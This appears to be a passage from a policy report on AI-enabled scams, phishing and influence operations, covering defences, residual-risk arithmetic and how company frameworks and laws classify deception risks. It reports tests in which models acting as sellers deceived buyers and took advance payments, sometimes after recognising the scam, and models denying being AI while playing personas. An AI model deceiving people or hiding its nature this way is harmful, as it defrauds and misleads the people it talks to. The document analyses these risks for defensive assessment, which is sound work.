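Much of the evidence from real campaigns fits this argument. DCWeekly's operators doubled their output, but the known successes of 2026 depended on editors, schools and a politician. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes an even clearer example, Operation Overload. The campaign used free AI tools to produce what researchers called a "content explosion", then emailed hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers asking them to investigate its fakes. Its operators apparently hoped that the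 fact-checkers would supply an audience.

Hackenburg and colleagues found strong effects but accept part of the sceptical case. They note that the number of people who see a piece of content varies far more than how persuasive it is, so exposure can matter more for mass persuasion. For example, a newspaper with a thousand times the readers would have more influence than an AI twice as persuasive as a human writer.

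The main reply is that AI accounts can distribute posts as well as write them. A group of coordinated AI personas could like, answer and share one another's posts, which might lead a platform's ranking system to show those posts to real users. The personas could also make an opinion look widely held. Someone who reads the same complaint from 20 apparently unconnected neighbours may conclude that the whole town shares it, even if no single post is very convincing.

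Suppose a town's online forum has 2,000 members, 30 of whom post regularly. A campaign adds 15 AI personas, which spend six months discussing parking and rubbish collection before they start criticising a candidate for mayor. They make up a third of the regular posters. Because the campaign has reached only one community on one platform, it would be Category 1 on the Breakout Scale, but it might still influence a close local election.

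*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for campaigns that try to go viral, but not for those that try to build relationships or become part of a community. The paper cites a case from April 2025, in which Anthropic found a commercial service using Claude with fake personas to promote its clients' political views. Anthropic said new measures were needed for such campaigns, which it expected to become more common.

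More recent cases include some of the necessary parts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. This approach uses the influencer's audience instead of building a new one. The operators also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. The case shows that operators are trying to automate distribution, but not that they have changed many people's views.

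The Iranian comments are the most direct recent evidence against the reply, since AI wrote them in batches and few people responded. But a batch of comments is a weak version of the idea, because the accounts would need histories, relationships and consistent personalities to resemble the personas in the town forum. Platforms may also close the accounts before they acquire any of these, although replacements can be cheap.

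Investigators find crude networks more easily than careful ones, so the campaigns they report may be less effective than those they miss. This alone does not make undetected success likely. The published cases are good evidence that mass posting achieves little by itself, but they leave the effect of patient, coordinated personas largely untested.

A campaign could also get around the distribution problem by using conversations that people already have with chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls such a system can decide which positions it argues for. A developer that tilted its chatbot's answers could reach these users without fake accounts or cooperation from editors. Most outside propagandists don't have that power, so this possibility bears more on the influence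 of AI companies than on what their models add to an ordinary covert campaign.

When platforms remove a network of AI personas, they could test the argument about apparent consensus by asking members of the affected groups what they believe and what they think their neighbours believe. They could then compare the answers with those from similar groups the personas had not yet joined. If people in the affected groups overestimated local support for the campaign's position but held the same views as people in the comparison groups, the personas would have made the position look more popular without yet persuading anyone to adopt it.

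## Checking which defences still stop the harm

Most of the experiments described so far removed the defences that a real attack would meet. The university in Braunschweig let every test email past its spam filter, and nobody in the week-long chat experiment had to get a payment past a bank. In a real attack, the model may refuse to help, its provider may close the account, a filter may catch the message, or the recipient may not believe it. Even if the recipient is deceived, a stolen password may not be enough to log in, and the bank may stop the payment. Influence campaigns face fewer of these obstacles because they rarely need a password or a payment from their audience.

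### Whether models refuse

Mai and colleagues found that models were stricter about technical crime than about deceiving people. Answers were scored out of 6, where 1 means a refusal. Answers to openly criminal requests averaged about 1.2 for identity theft, 1.5 for romance scams and 1.6 for impersonating a chief executive.

A model can also recognise a harmful request and still carry it out. *GuardPhish* (2026) covers eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some were good at labelling requests as phishing but often wrote the phishing messages anyway. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 8B, produced usable phishing for 4% of email requests and 33.5% of text-message requests, so a refusal rate for one channel may not apply to another.

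Those tests asked models for material that a criminal could use. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) instead had ten current models run the conversation. Each model played both the buyer and a marketplace seller who offers free furniture but asks for a delivery fee in advance. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%). The table shows six of the models, with 120 conversations each. It omits the few conversations with these six models in which the buyer walked away or the two sides settled nothing.

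| Seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Took money in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 |
| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 1 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 |

Opus, Sonnet and GPT would score about the same on a test that counted only refusals, although GPT took the money more than three times as often as Opus. Squire therefore recommends scoring what happens to the victim's money. In 133 conversations, the model acting as the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages but still took the money.

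Squire designed the simulated buyers to be persuadable, so the 61% is not a success rate against people. Each model also played both buyer and seller, so a low figure could reflect a wary buyer as easily as an honest seller. But a fraudster needs only one willing model, and the results show that most of these models were willing to deceive buyers.

### Whether models admit to being AI

A model could also protect people by admitting that it is an AI. Gressel and colleagues put five direct questions to three leading models of 2025, 20 times each, while the models played a scam persona. The models did not admit to being an AI in any of the 300 answers.

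In *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from AISI, 17 text models admitted to being AI between 8% and 92% of the time when asked directly. A single added instruction cut the rate to between 3% and 27%, even among the best performers. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports a similar drop, from over 99% under neutral instructions to 36.2% when the model had a professional role. An assessor therefore can't use a rate measured on a plain chatbot to predict how often a model posing as a financial adviser will admit to being AI.

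Many victims would never ask whether they are talking to an AI. Only 31% of the people in *RealityTest* asked directly, although the researchers had told them to find out. Direct questions were rarest in scenarios involving deception. In dating scenarios, people may have worried about offending a real match.

### Why single messages are hard to police

Whether a friendly message is harmful depends on what the sender plans to do. An honest invitation to speak at a conference can have the same wording as one that starts an attack. They differ in who sent them and where the link leads, which a model asked to write the invitation usually can't check.

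Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, on 250 synthetic romance-baiting dialogues. Each dialogue covered a week of chat, up to the point where a real gang would start asking for money. None of the filters correctly detected any of the dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but only because it misclassified innocent remarks as something like harassment.

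This result mostly reflects what the filters look for. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of tax scams, which contain threats and urgent demands. The other two caught no scams of any kind, because OpenAI and Google designed them mainly to find abusive language. All three also checked each message separately. The experiment shows that these tools don't protect against romance baiting, but it doesn't show that detection is impossible.

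If scams were rare, even a much better detector could flag mostly innocent conversations. Suppose one friendly conversation in 10,000 belongs to a scam, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest (the numbers are invented). In a million conversations, it would flag 90 from scams and about 10,000 innocent ones.

### What providers can see

A provider has more evidence of a user's intent when it looks at the whole account. Someone who carries on 40 online romances under different names, and also asks for images of forged passports, is unlikely to be writing fiction. This is a good reason to monitor accounts, which OpenAI prefers to testing models for persuasion before release.

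Gressel and colleagues suggest looking for conversations that quickly become intimate and then turn to money. But in the scam compounds, senior staff take over before the large payments begin. If they write their own messages or use another company's model, the provider of the original model sees only the friendly messages that came before.

AI companies cannot refuse requests or ban users when attackers run open-weight models on their own computers, because the requests never reach them. Czybik and colleagues generated their emails this way. Chen and colleagues make the same point about screening requests for criminal intent, which works only for services that receive the requests.

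Monitoring can still do some good. All the compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI used ChatGPT, although other models were available, and Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards frustrated beginners on crime forums. To estimate the benefit, an assessor has to find out how many banned users give up and how many switch to another model, which a count of bans doesn't show.

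### Filters on incoming mail

When Czybik and colleagues tested the university's mail defences separately from the trial, these flagged only one of 3,949 emails.

That is a very poor result, but the test may have been harder than a real attack. If it used the trial's harmless links, a filter that inspects the destination would have found nothing wrong, whereas a real phishing link leads to a page that collects passwords.

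Chen and colleagues tested ten phishing detectors on collections of human-written and AI-written messages. Nine of the ten did worse on the AI-written collections. The detector that did best on human-written phishing scored 0.78 there and 0.53 on the AI-written collections, where 1 is perfect sorting and 0 is no better than chance. The collections also differed in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole drop.

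Two further tests controlled for this better. In the first, the researchers rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways, and detection changed significantly. In the second, they kept the instructions the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. One detector caught 7.4% of the messages written by a DeepSeek model, and another caught 87.8%. But the two had almost the same overall score, about 0.20, so the second detector was probably also flagging a lot of innocent mail. An assessor should ask how often a filter flags innocent mail as well as how much phishing it catches, and should ask for results on phishing written by more than one AI model.

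### Controls that don't depend on spotting AI

Other defences work the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

| Control | How it stops the attack | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | A fake site gets nothing that opens the real account | Victims who send the money themselves |
| Call-back check | Staff confirm a request using a number they already had | Requests that staff don't check; online friends with no independent number |
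| Payment delay | The victim and the bank have time to notice | Victims who still believe the story when the delay ends |
| Reimbursement duty | Banks save money by preventing scams | Payments that the duty doesn't cover |
| Account and SIM registration | Each fake identity costs more | Real identities that people sell or rent out |
| Action against money mules | Thieves have fewer accounts to send money to | Cryptocurrency |

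Call-back checks work because the attacker doesn't supply the number. In Squire's test, the only buyers who often refused to pay were those who wanted proof of a real, findable person. They paid in 21% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam, compared with 87% to 92% for the others. But some sellers invented a name and a phone number, which the buyers had no way to ring. Kimi gave these buyers a number in 16 conversations and got paid in all 16. At Arup, the employee discovered the fraud by contacting head office. Doing so before the first of the 15 transfers would probably have prevented the loss.

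Such cases show how a check can work, but not how often people carry it out. There is much less evidence for call-back checks, payment delays and SIM registration than for reimbursement, so an assessor should use wide ranges when estimating their effects.

### Login security

A passkey is a cryptographic key stored on the user's device, and it works only with the genuine website. Even a user fooled by a fake login page has no password to type into it. Codes sent by text message are weaker. Computer Weekly describes how criminals can intercept them by getting the victim's phone number moved to another SIM card. ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day* reports that attackers also get past ordinary multi-factor login by placing themselves between the user and the real site.

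Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now recommends passkeys to the public wherever a service supports them, a change it explains in *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026). It doesn't yet recommend them for business applications.

The best-known figure for login security is a poor measure of protection against phishing. According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), multi-factor login can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. But Help Net Security's *What Microsoft's 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement* notes that more than 97% of those attacks involve guessing passwords. If guessing made up exactly 97% and multi-factor login stopped all of it, it would need to stop only two-thirds of the other attacks to reach 99%.

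Japan may provide a better measure. *Japan's Online Brokerage Fraud Drops 21% in May* (Kirui, 2025) reports that hijackers made 2,910 unauthorised transactions in customers' brokerage accounts in April 2025, worth about ¥290 billion, and 2,289 in May, worth about ¥200 billion. These sums are the value of the trades, not what customers lost. The hijackers sold customers' shares and bought obscure stocks to push up the price of their own holdings in those stocks.

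Japan's financial regulator, the FSA (2026), asked brokers to make phishing-resistant login mandatory by the end of June 2026, and noted that incidents were still occurring that spring. Comparing account hijackings before and after the deadline would show how much the change reduced theft. It would have to include every broker, because attackers had already begun moving from large firms to smaller ones.

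### Making banks pay

The best-measured control is the requirement, in force since October 2024, that British banks refund many victims of authorised push payment fraud. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that this cut losses over Faster Payments, Britain's instant transfer system, by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which commissioned the evaluation, also reports nearly 35,000 fewer scams.

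The 21% reduction applies only to Faster Payments. The £73 million is about 15% of all authorised push payment fraud in 2024, and the national total still rose in 2025. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) warns that some fraud may have moved outside the scope of the duty. If a third of the £73 million had moved, the real reduction would be about £49 million.

The PSR points out that the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, and treats this as a sign that the incentives are working. That may be right, but firms that have just had an unusually bad year tend to improve anyway.

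An assessment should record refunds separately from prevention. In the 18 months to March 2026, victims got back 88% of the money lost in scams that the duty covers, or £316 million, according to the PSR (2026). Refunds help victims greatly, but they move the loss to the banks, and the fraudsters may still have the money. The PSR found no indication that refunds had made people significantly less cautious.

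### Mule accounts and fake identities

Some payment firms receive stolen money at far higher rates than others. Plenitude's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR* reports that smaller firms had fraud rates 41 times higher by value than the 14 largest banking groups. Because this is a rate, it doesn't mean that most stolen money went to small firms. It suggests where regulators could look for mule accounts, but it doesn't show how much fraud closing them would prevent.

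Registration rules mainly raise the attacker's costs, which matters more when conversation is nearly free. With four of the models in Squire's test, the seller's side of the conversation cost less than half a cent per payment. The seller asked for $70, or $35 upfront and the rest on delivery. The scam compounds paid $70 to $100 for an identity good enough for a social media profile. At that price, a seller whose account was closed after one victim would make no profit, however cheap the AI was. The same cost would barely matter to a romance-baiting gang that takes $50,000 from one person.

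### Calculating residual risk

Residual risk is the risk left after defences. An assessor can estimate it by multiplying the harm expected without defences by the share that gets past each one:

residual harm = harm without defences × share past defence 1 × share past defence 2 × …

The share of attempts that each defence stops has to be measured only on the attempts that reach it. If a bank mostly catches crude scams that the mail filter would already have stopped, combining their separate success rates counts the same benefit twice.

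The shares also have to allow for attackers who try again elsewhere. Suppose refusals and bans block 40% of attackers, but three-quarters of those blocked switch to another model. Then only 10% of all attackers stop, and 90% get past. The table uses that 90% along with other invented figures.

| Defence | Share of phishing harm that gets past | Share of romance-baiting harm that gets past |
|---|---|---|
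| Refusals and bans | 90% | 90% |
| Message filters | 80% | 100% |
| Phishing-resistant login | 50% | 100% |
| Bank controls | 70% | 70% |
| Residual harm | 25% | 63% |

The share of harm that gets past these defences is two and a half times as high for romance baiting as for phishing, because romance-baiting victims willingly send the money. The phishing share could rise to 38% if attackers took half of the attempts that login security blocks and aimed them at people without it, because 75% of attempts would then get past login security instead of 50%.

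The harm AI adds after defences needs a separate calculation. Suppose phishing would cause £1 million of harm without AI and £1.5 million with it, before any defences. If 25.2% of the harm gets through in both cases (the table's figure before rounding), AI adds £126,000. But if a filter that stops a fifth of other phishing messages stops none of the AI-written ones, 31.5% of the harm gets through with AI, and AI adds about £220,000. An experiment that switches off the filters misses this difference, so it can underestimate AI's effect.

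Removing each defence from the calculation in turn shows which figures most need checking. Removing phishing-resistant login would double the residual phishing harm in the table, while removing refusals and bans would raise it by only a ninth. For phishing, an assessor should therefore find out how many targets use passkeys before spending much time on the model's refusal rate. For romance baiting, the bank's figure matters most, and the British 21% would be too optimistic for a gang that takes payment in cryptocurrency.

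## How AI companies and laws classify these risks

An AI company's duty to plan for the harm that gets past these defences depends largely on how its rules classify that harm. Several developers publish safety frameworks, which are rules for identifying, testing and limiting severe risks from their models. Most set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. California, New York and the European Union have also defined severe AI risks.

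These rules classify deception differently. Suppose an AI system ran thousands of romance-baiting scams without human help. Meta's framework would treat that as a cybersecurity risk, and one of OpenAI's frameworks would probably treat it as a loss of control over AI. Anthropic's main safety policy has no threshold for it.

### How OpenAI dropped persuasion and brought part of it back

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, with four ratings from low to critical. A medium rating for persuasion meant that a model's writing was about as persuasive as a typical news article, and a critical rating meant that the model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high or critical after safeguards. In 2024 it rated GPT-4o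 borderline medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories.

OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable route from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
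- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale or cost with older tools, such as those available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion does not fit these criteria. It did not assess each one, but pointed to its definition of severe harm, which sets a very high threshold. Losses reported to the FBI in 2025 for all types of internet crime totaled $20.9 billion, only about a tenth of $200 billion. Election interference is harder to compare with this threshold because its main harm can't be counted in deaths or dollars. OpenAI also argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society, citing its work on standards for tracing the origin of online content as an example.

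OpenAI still prohibits political manipulation and investigates influence campaigns, but its 2025 framework doesn't require it to test how persuasive a model is before release. Social engineering appears only within a research category called "long-range autonomy", which covers a model's ability to carry out a task such as a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI studies research categories but has not set capability thresholds for them.

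OpenAI brought back part of the old category in May 2026 in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. The framework lists four "systemic" risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Its definition of harmful manipulation names influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democracy. The definition doesn't mention financial fraud, though fraud could still fit because the list of examples is open-ended.

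The document describes three tiers of model ability for each of the other three risks but none for harmful manipulation, so there is no defined level for a model to cross. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It prefers to monitor for misuse after release, arguing that this suits risks such as influence operations better than testing the model beforehand. Evidence from real campaigns is consistent with that argument, because their reach depended heavily on editors and audiences, which a test of the model would leave out.

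OpenAI brought persuasion back in a compliance document but not in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's own view of the most serious risks. This suggests that it did so mainly because of regulation.

### The single-incident test

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic, which endorsed the law, says one of its key requirements is to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law leaves the choice of tests largely to the developer.

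SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. OpenAI's compliance document uses almost the same test but mentions only deaths, not serious injuries.

The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things:

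- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The statute defines theft to include false pretences, or obtaining property through deceit. A very large fraud can therefore qualify, but only if the AI commits it without meaningful human oversight. A gang whose workers use a chatbot to translate their messages would not qualify under this part of the definition, however much it stole. An influence campaign would not qualify just by changing opinions or votes, because neither is a listed crime.

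OpenAI's compliance document places similar autonomous crimes, including theft, under loss of control. A scam run entirely by AI could therefore fall into a different category from the influence campaigns that OpenAI defines as harmful manipulation, even if both relied on the same ability to deceive people.

The $1 billion threshold would exclude every individual fraud described so far. Arup lost about $25 million, one-fortieth of that amount. The AI-linked complaints to the FBI involved an average loss of about $40,000, so reaching $1 billion would take about 25,000 such victims. The $893 million total for all AI-linked complaints in 2025 would fall short even if it had come from one incident.

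Whether scams against private individuals can reach the size threshold depends on what counts as one incident. The definition doesn't settle whether an AI system that defrauds 25,000 people over six months has caused one incident or 25,000. A large automated campaign could reach the threshold if all its thefts count as one incident, but almost no consumer scam could if each theft counts separately. A single deception that led a bank to transfer more than $1 billion would reach it on either reading.

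SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The small models that wrote the phishing emails in the Braunschweig experiment were trained with far fewer.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Descriptions of the act that give the 100-person figure may therefore be based on the earlier text.

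### How the European category differs

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risks" as risks that come from the most capable general-purpose models and can spread widely. They include serious harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum death toll or financial loss, and the harm doesn't have to come from one incident.

Developers can use the EU's *Code of Practice* to show that they meet the Act's obligations, although following it is not conclusive proof. OpenAI's compliance document lists the same four risks that the Code names. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, drew mainly on the Code to write a sample safety framework that developers can adapt.

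The Code describes harmful manipulation as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. OpenAI's shorter definition doesn't include these decision-makers, so it fits social engineering aimed at one powerful person less well.

A campaign that slowly changed the political views of millions could fit the European category while falling far short of California's test. Fraud is harder to place in the European category. A mass scam uses deception to change the behaviour of many people, so it arguably fits the wording, but the Code's description of the harm focuses on democracy and fundamental rights. The Arup employee could transfer millions of dollars, but a finance worker is probably not the kind of high-stakes decision-maker the drafters had in mind.

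Besides publishing a description of their methods, companies that sign the Code must base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code in July 2025.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a November comparison of company rules, lists manipulation among DeepMind's misuse risks but not among OpenAI's tracked categories. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) presents the addition as a way to put DeepMind's own research on manipulation into practice.

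Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, keeps the threshold but labels it exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions with people. This must also be reasonably likely to add to expected harm "at severe scale", which the framework does not quantify.

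The definition is broad enough to include some fraud. An AI that persuaded many people to hand over their savings would change both their beliefs and their behaviour, and finance was one of the three subjects in DeepMind's manipulation experiments. But the framework has no fraud category and doesn't mention scams.

Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each threshold. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, DeepMind must make a safety case, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It must also protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards.

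For this threshold, Google DeepMind recommends "Security Level 2+", the second level on RAND's five-level scale with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-government attackers. DeepMind gives two reasons for not choosing more expensive security: the "lower velocity" of the harm, which would build up more slowly than in some other scenarios, and the "viability of social defenses", meaning that society could protect itself against large-scale misuse.

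For this threshold, manipulation's "lower velocity" refers to how quickly the harm reaches a severe scale across society. A scam call can take someone's savings in minutes, but a stolen model might need months to deceive enough people to reach that scale, which would give banks, platforms and the public some time to respond.

Despite these reasons, DeepMind recommends the same security level, Level 2+, for manipulation as for weapons and cyberattacks. The clearer difference is that version 3.1 added a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, to catch harm that is "significant but not severe", but did not add one for manipulation. The framework therefore does not cover a model that could cause significant but not severe harm through deception.

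### Meta's category for fraud

Meta has the clearest rule on fraud. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* (2025) listed widespread economic damage from "scaled long form fraud and scams" as a catastrophic outcome, labelled "Cyber 3". In its scenario, AI automates a whole scam, from building the relationship to moving the money, for much less than criminals would pay on the black market.

According to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the company replaced that document in April 2026 and also released a safety report on its Muse Spark model. The replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, keeps Cyber 3 and adds extortion. The outcome is now large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", with no dollar figure given.

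The new version also makes it easier for a model to qualify. Previously, AI had to automate the entire scam. Now, automating some of the work, such as choosing victims, writing messages or moving funds, could be enough if it makes scams much larger. For the two higher risk ratings, a model generally has to "substantially contribute" to a scenario, whereas the old top rating required it to "uniquely enable" one. A chatbot that wrote most of a gang's messages might therefore count in 2026, though it would not have in 2025.

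Meta's written rules now attach milder consequences to a high rating. The old instructions for the two higher ratings were "do not release" and "stop development", while under the new ones Meta can go ahead once it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk enough. The change may be smaller in practice, because the old version also called for safeguards to bring high-risk models down to a moderate rating.

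To test for Cyber 3, Meta asks experts to identify the biggest bottlenecks in current scams that AI might remove, then designs a test and sets a threshold for each one. Its examples include an AI that launders money through chains of accounts, and one that creates and runs tens of thousands of realistic accounts. This approach is better than testing only how convincing a model's messages are, because these steps are among the most likely to hold a gang back once AI can handle the conversations. Meta's framework doesn't include the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell from it how capable a model would have to be to meet them.

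Meta's framework also lists "scaled spear-phishing" among the abilities that could contribute to Cyber 1, a cyberattack that causes mass casualties or significant financial loss. But the first test for Cyber 1 is a set of simple hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each. If a model's success rate is below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates its risk as moderate or lower and doesn't require harder tests. A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at phishing could therefore be rated moderate or lower without anyone measuring its phishing.

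Meta has no category for influence campaigns. OpenAI says it based its criteria for including a risk partly on Meta's, and the two sets are almost the same. The main differences are that OpenAI also requires the risk to be measurable and defines severe harm with numbers. Meta sets no such numbers, so it can call large-scale fraud catastrophic without showing that it could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

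### Anthropic's two sets of rules

Anthropic also separates its own priorities from its legal duties. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. None covers fraud, social engineering or influence campaigns. The policy also has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so deception is not the only risk without one.

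In that policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic explains in a footnote that it deliberately uses the term's plain meaning instead of a legal definition such as the one in California's SB 53. A scam could therefore meet California's definition but not Anthropic's.

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* says the framework covers harmful manipulation, along with cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage and loss of control. The framework uses tiers to evaluate models against these risks, and Anthropic uses it to comply with SB 53 and other regulations.

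Anthropic has also proposed rules for governments to adopt. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would focus on harms that are severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. Meta and OpenAI also consider whether a harm is hard to reverse, but their criteria include harms that people feel immediately as well.

### Comparing the rules

The table compares the main rules. "Possible" means that the wording could cover the activity but doesn't name it.

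| Rules | Fraud | Social engineering | Influence campaigns | Harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | Only in a research category | No, dropped in 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, compliance document | Autonomous theft, under loss of control | Possible | Yes, without tiers | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident |
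| Google DeepMind | Possible | Possible | Possible, under harmful manipulation | "Severe scale", with no figure |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, within scams and cyberattacks | No | Large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, with no figure |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No | No | No | Existential or globally destabilising harm |
| California's SB 53 | If AI acts without meaningful human oversight | Only as part of a listed crime or cyberattack | No | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident |
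| EU *Code of Practice* | Possible | Possible, if aimed at high-stakes decision-makers | Yes | Serious effects on society, with no figure |

A company can list a risk without specifying any test result that would delay a release, so an assessor who reads that a company "covers manipulation" should check which document the claim refers to and whether that document sets a threshold.

The baseline also affects whether a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's "net new" criterion gives tools from 2021 as an example of a baseline, and DeepMind sets its misuse thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. In 2026, Meta changed its baseline from what criminals could already do with existing tools to what they could do without general-purpose AI. These fixed baselines keep developers from overlooking risk that builds up in small steps, as they might if they compared each model only with the last.

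However, companies can still use a moving baseline when deciding whether to release a model. Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. OpenAI may make a similar adjustment for the risks it tracks, but only if overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase, it announces the change, and its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

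This exception could matter a lot for deception, because anyone can already download models that write convincing phishing emails. DeepMind's manipulation threshold is measured against a world without generative AI, so a new DeepMind model could reach it and still need only modest safeguards because an equally manipulative model was already available.

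## Deciding whether catastrophic-risk assessments give these domains too little weight

Someone who says that catastrophic-risk assessments underweight fraud and manipulation may mean that assessors underestimate the expected harm, that they leave out scenarios in which deception leads to disaster, or that they ignore evidence from fraud that would help them judge other risks. One of these claims can be right while the others are wrong. For example, a company could know exactly what AI scams cost each year but never have considered how someone might use a cloned voice during a war.

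Some assessments may not estimate the risk from manipulation at all. Under its compliance framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but not yet from manipulation. A missing estimate can easily have the same effect as an estimate of zero when a company decides where to spend its effort.

### Adding up many small losses

A fraud campaign would need about 25,000 victims, at the average loss in AI-linked complaints to the FBI, to reach the $1 billion threshold in California's law and OpenAI's compliance framework. Both count only losses from a single incident, so whether such a campaign could qualify depends on whether its many frauds are treated as one incident.

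| What counts as one incident | What it would take to reach $1 billion |
|---|---|
| One victim's loss | A loss 25,000 times the average |
| Everything one operator steals | About 310 times the average revenue of the scams that Chainalysis linked to AI vendors |
| Everything one model causes in a year | About 14% of the cryptocurrency investment fraud reported to the FBI in 2025, if the model caused those losses |

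It makes the most sense to count all the harm caused by one operator as a single incident. If a company sold contaminated medicine for six months, we would treat the poisonings as one incident, because they share a cause and a recall would have prevented the later ones. By the same reasoning, a gang whose AI system defrauds 25,000 people should count as one incident.

Counting all the harm done with one model as a single incident is harder to defend. Gangs that use the same chatbot independently aren't acting together, and by this standard each year's telephone fraud would also count as one catastrophe. But a developer's decision to release a model affects all the gangs at once, so the developer needs to estimate the harm from all users together, minus what the same gangs would have stolen without the model. That estimate is useful for judging a release even if the total isn't called an incident.

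### Why catastrophe rules look for sudden harm

The best argument against counting accumulated losses is that catastrophe rules exist for harm that arrives too fast, or lasts too long, for anyone to learn from it and respond. Fraud usually leaves time to respond. By the time the gang in the example has defrauded 1,000 people of $40 million, 96% of the eventual $1 billion loss is still preventable.

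But someone has to notice, and victims in Gallup's survey reported about 20% of the costlier scams to federal authorities. Those 1,000 thefts might therefore produce 200 complaints, with many victims naming a different online friend, in a system that receives a million a year.

Consumer law and policing also deal with fraud already, sometimes successfully. Britain's refund rule cut losses on one payment system by about a fifth, and it didn't depend on testing language models. OpenAI similarly says that its other safety work covers many harms below the threshold of its Preparedness Framework, the stricter of its two sets of rules. It says it set the threshold high so that the most severe risks get enough attention. On this view, the framework leaves out scams because other work deals with them.

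However, OpenAI's framework does include some accumulated harm. Its "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, where the danger is a much larger volume of existing attacks. Automated romance baiting would likewise greatly increase the volume of existing scams.

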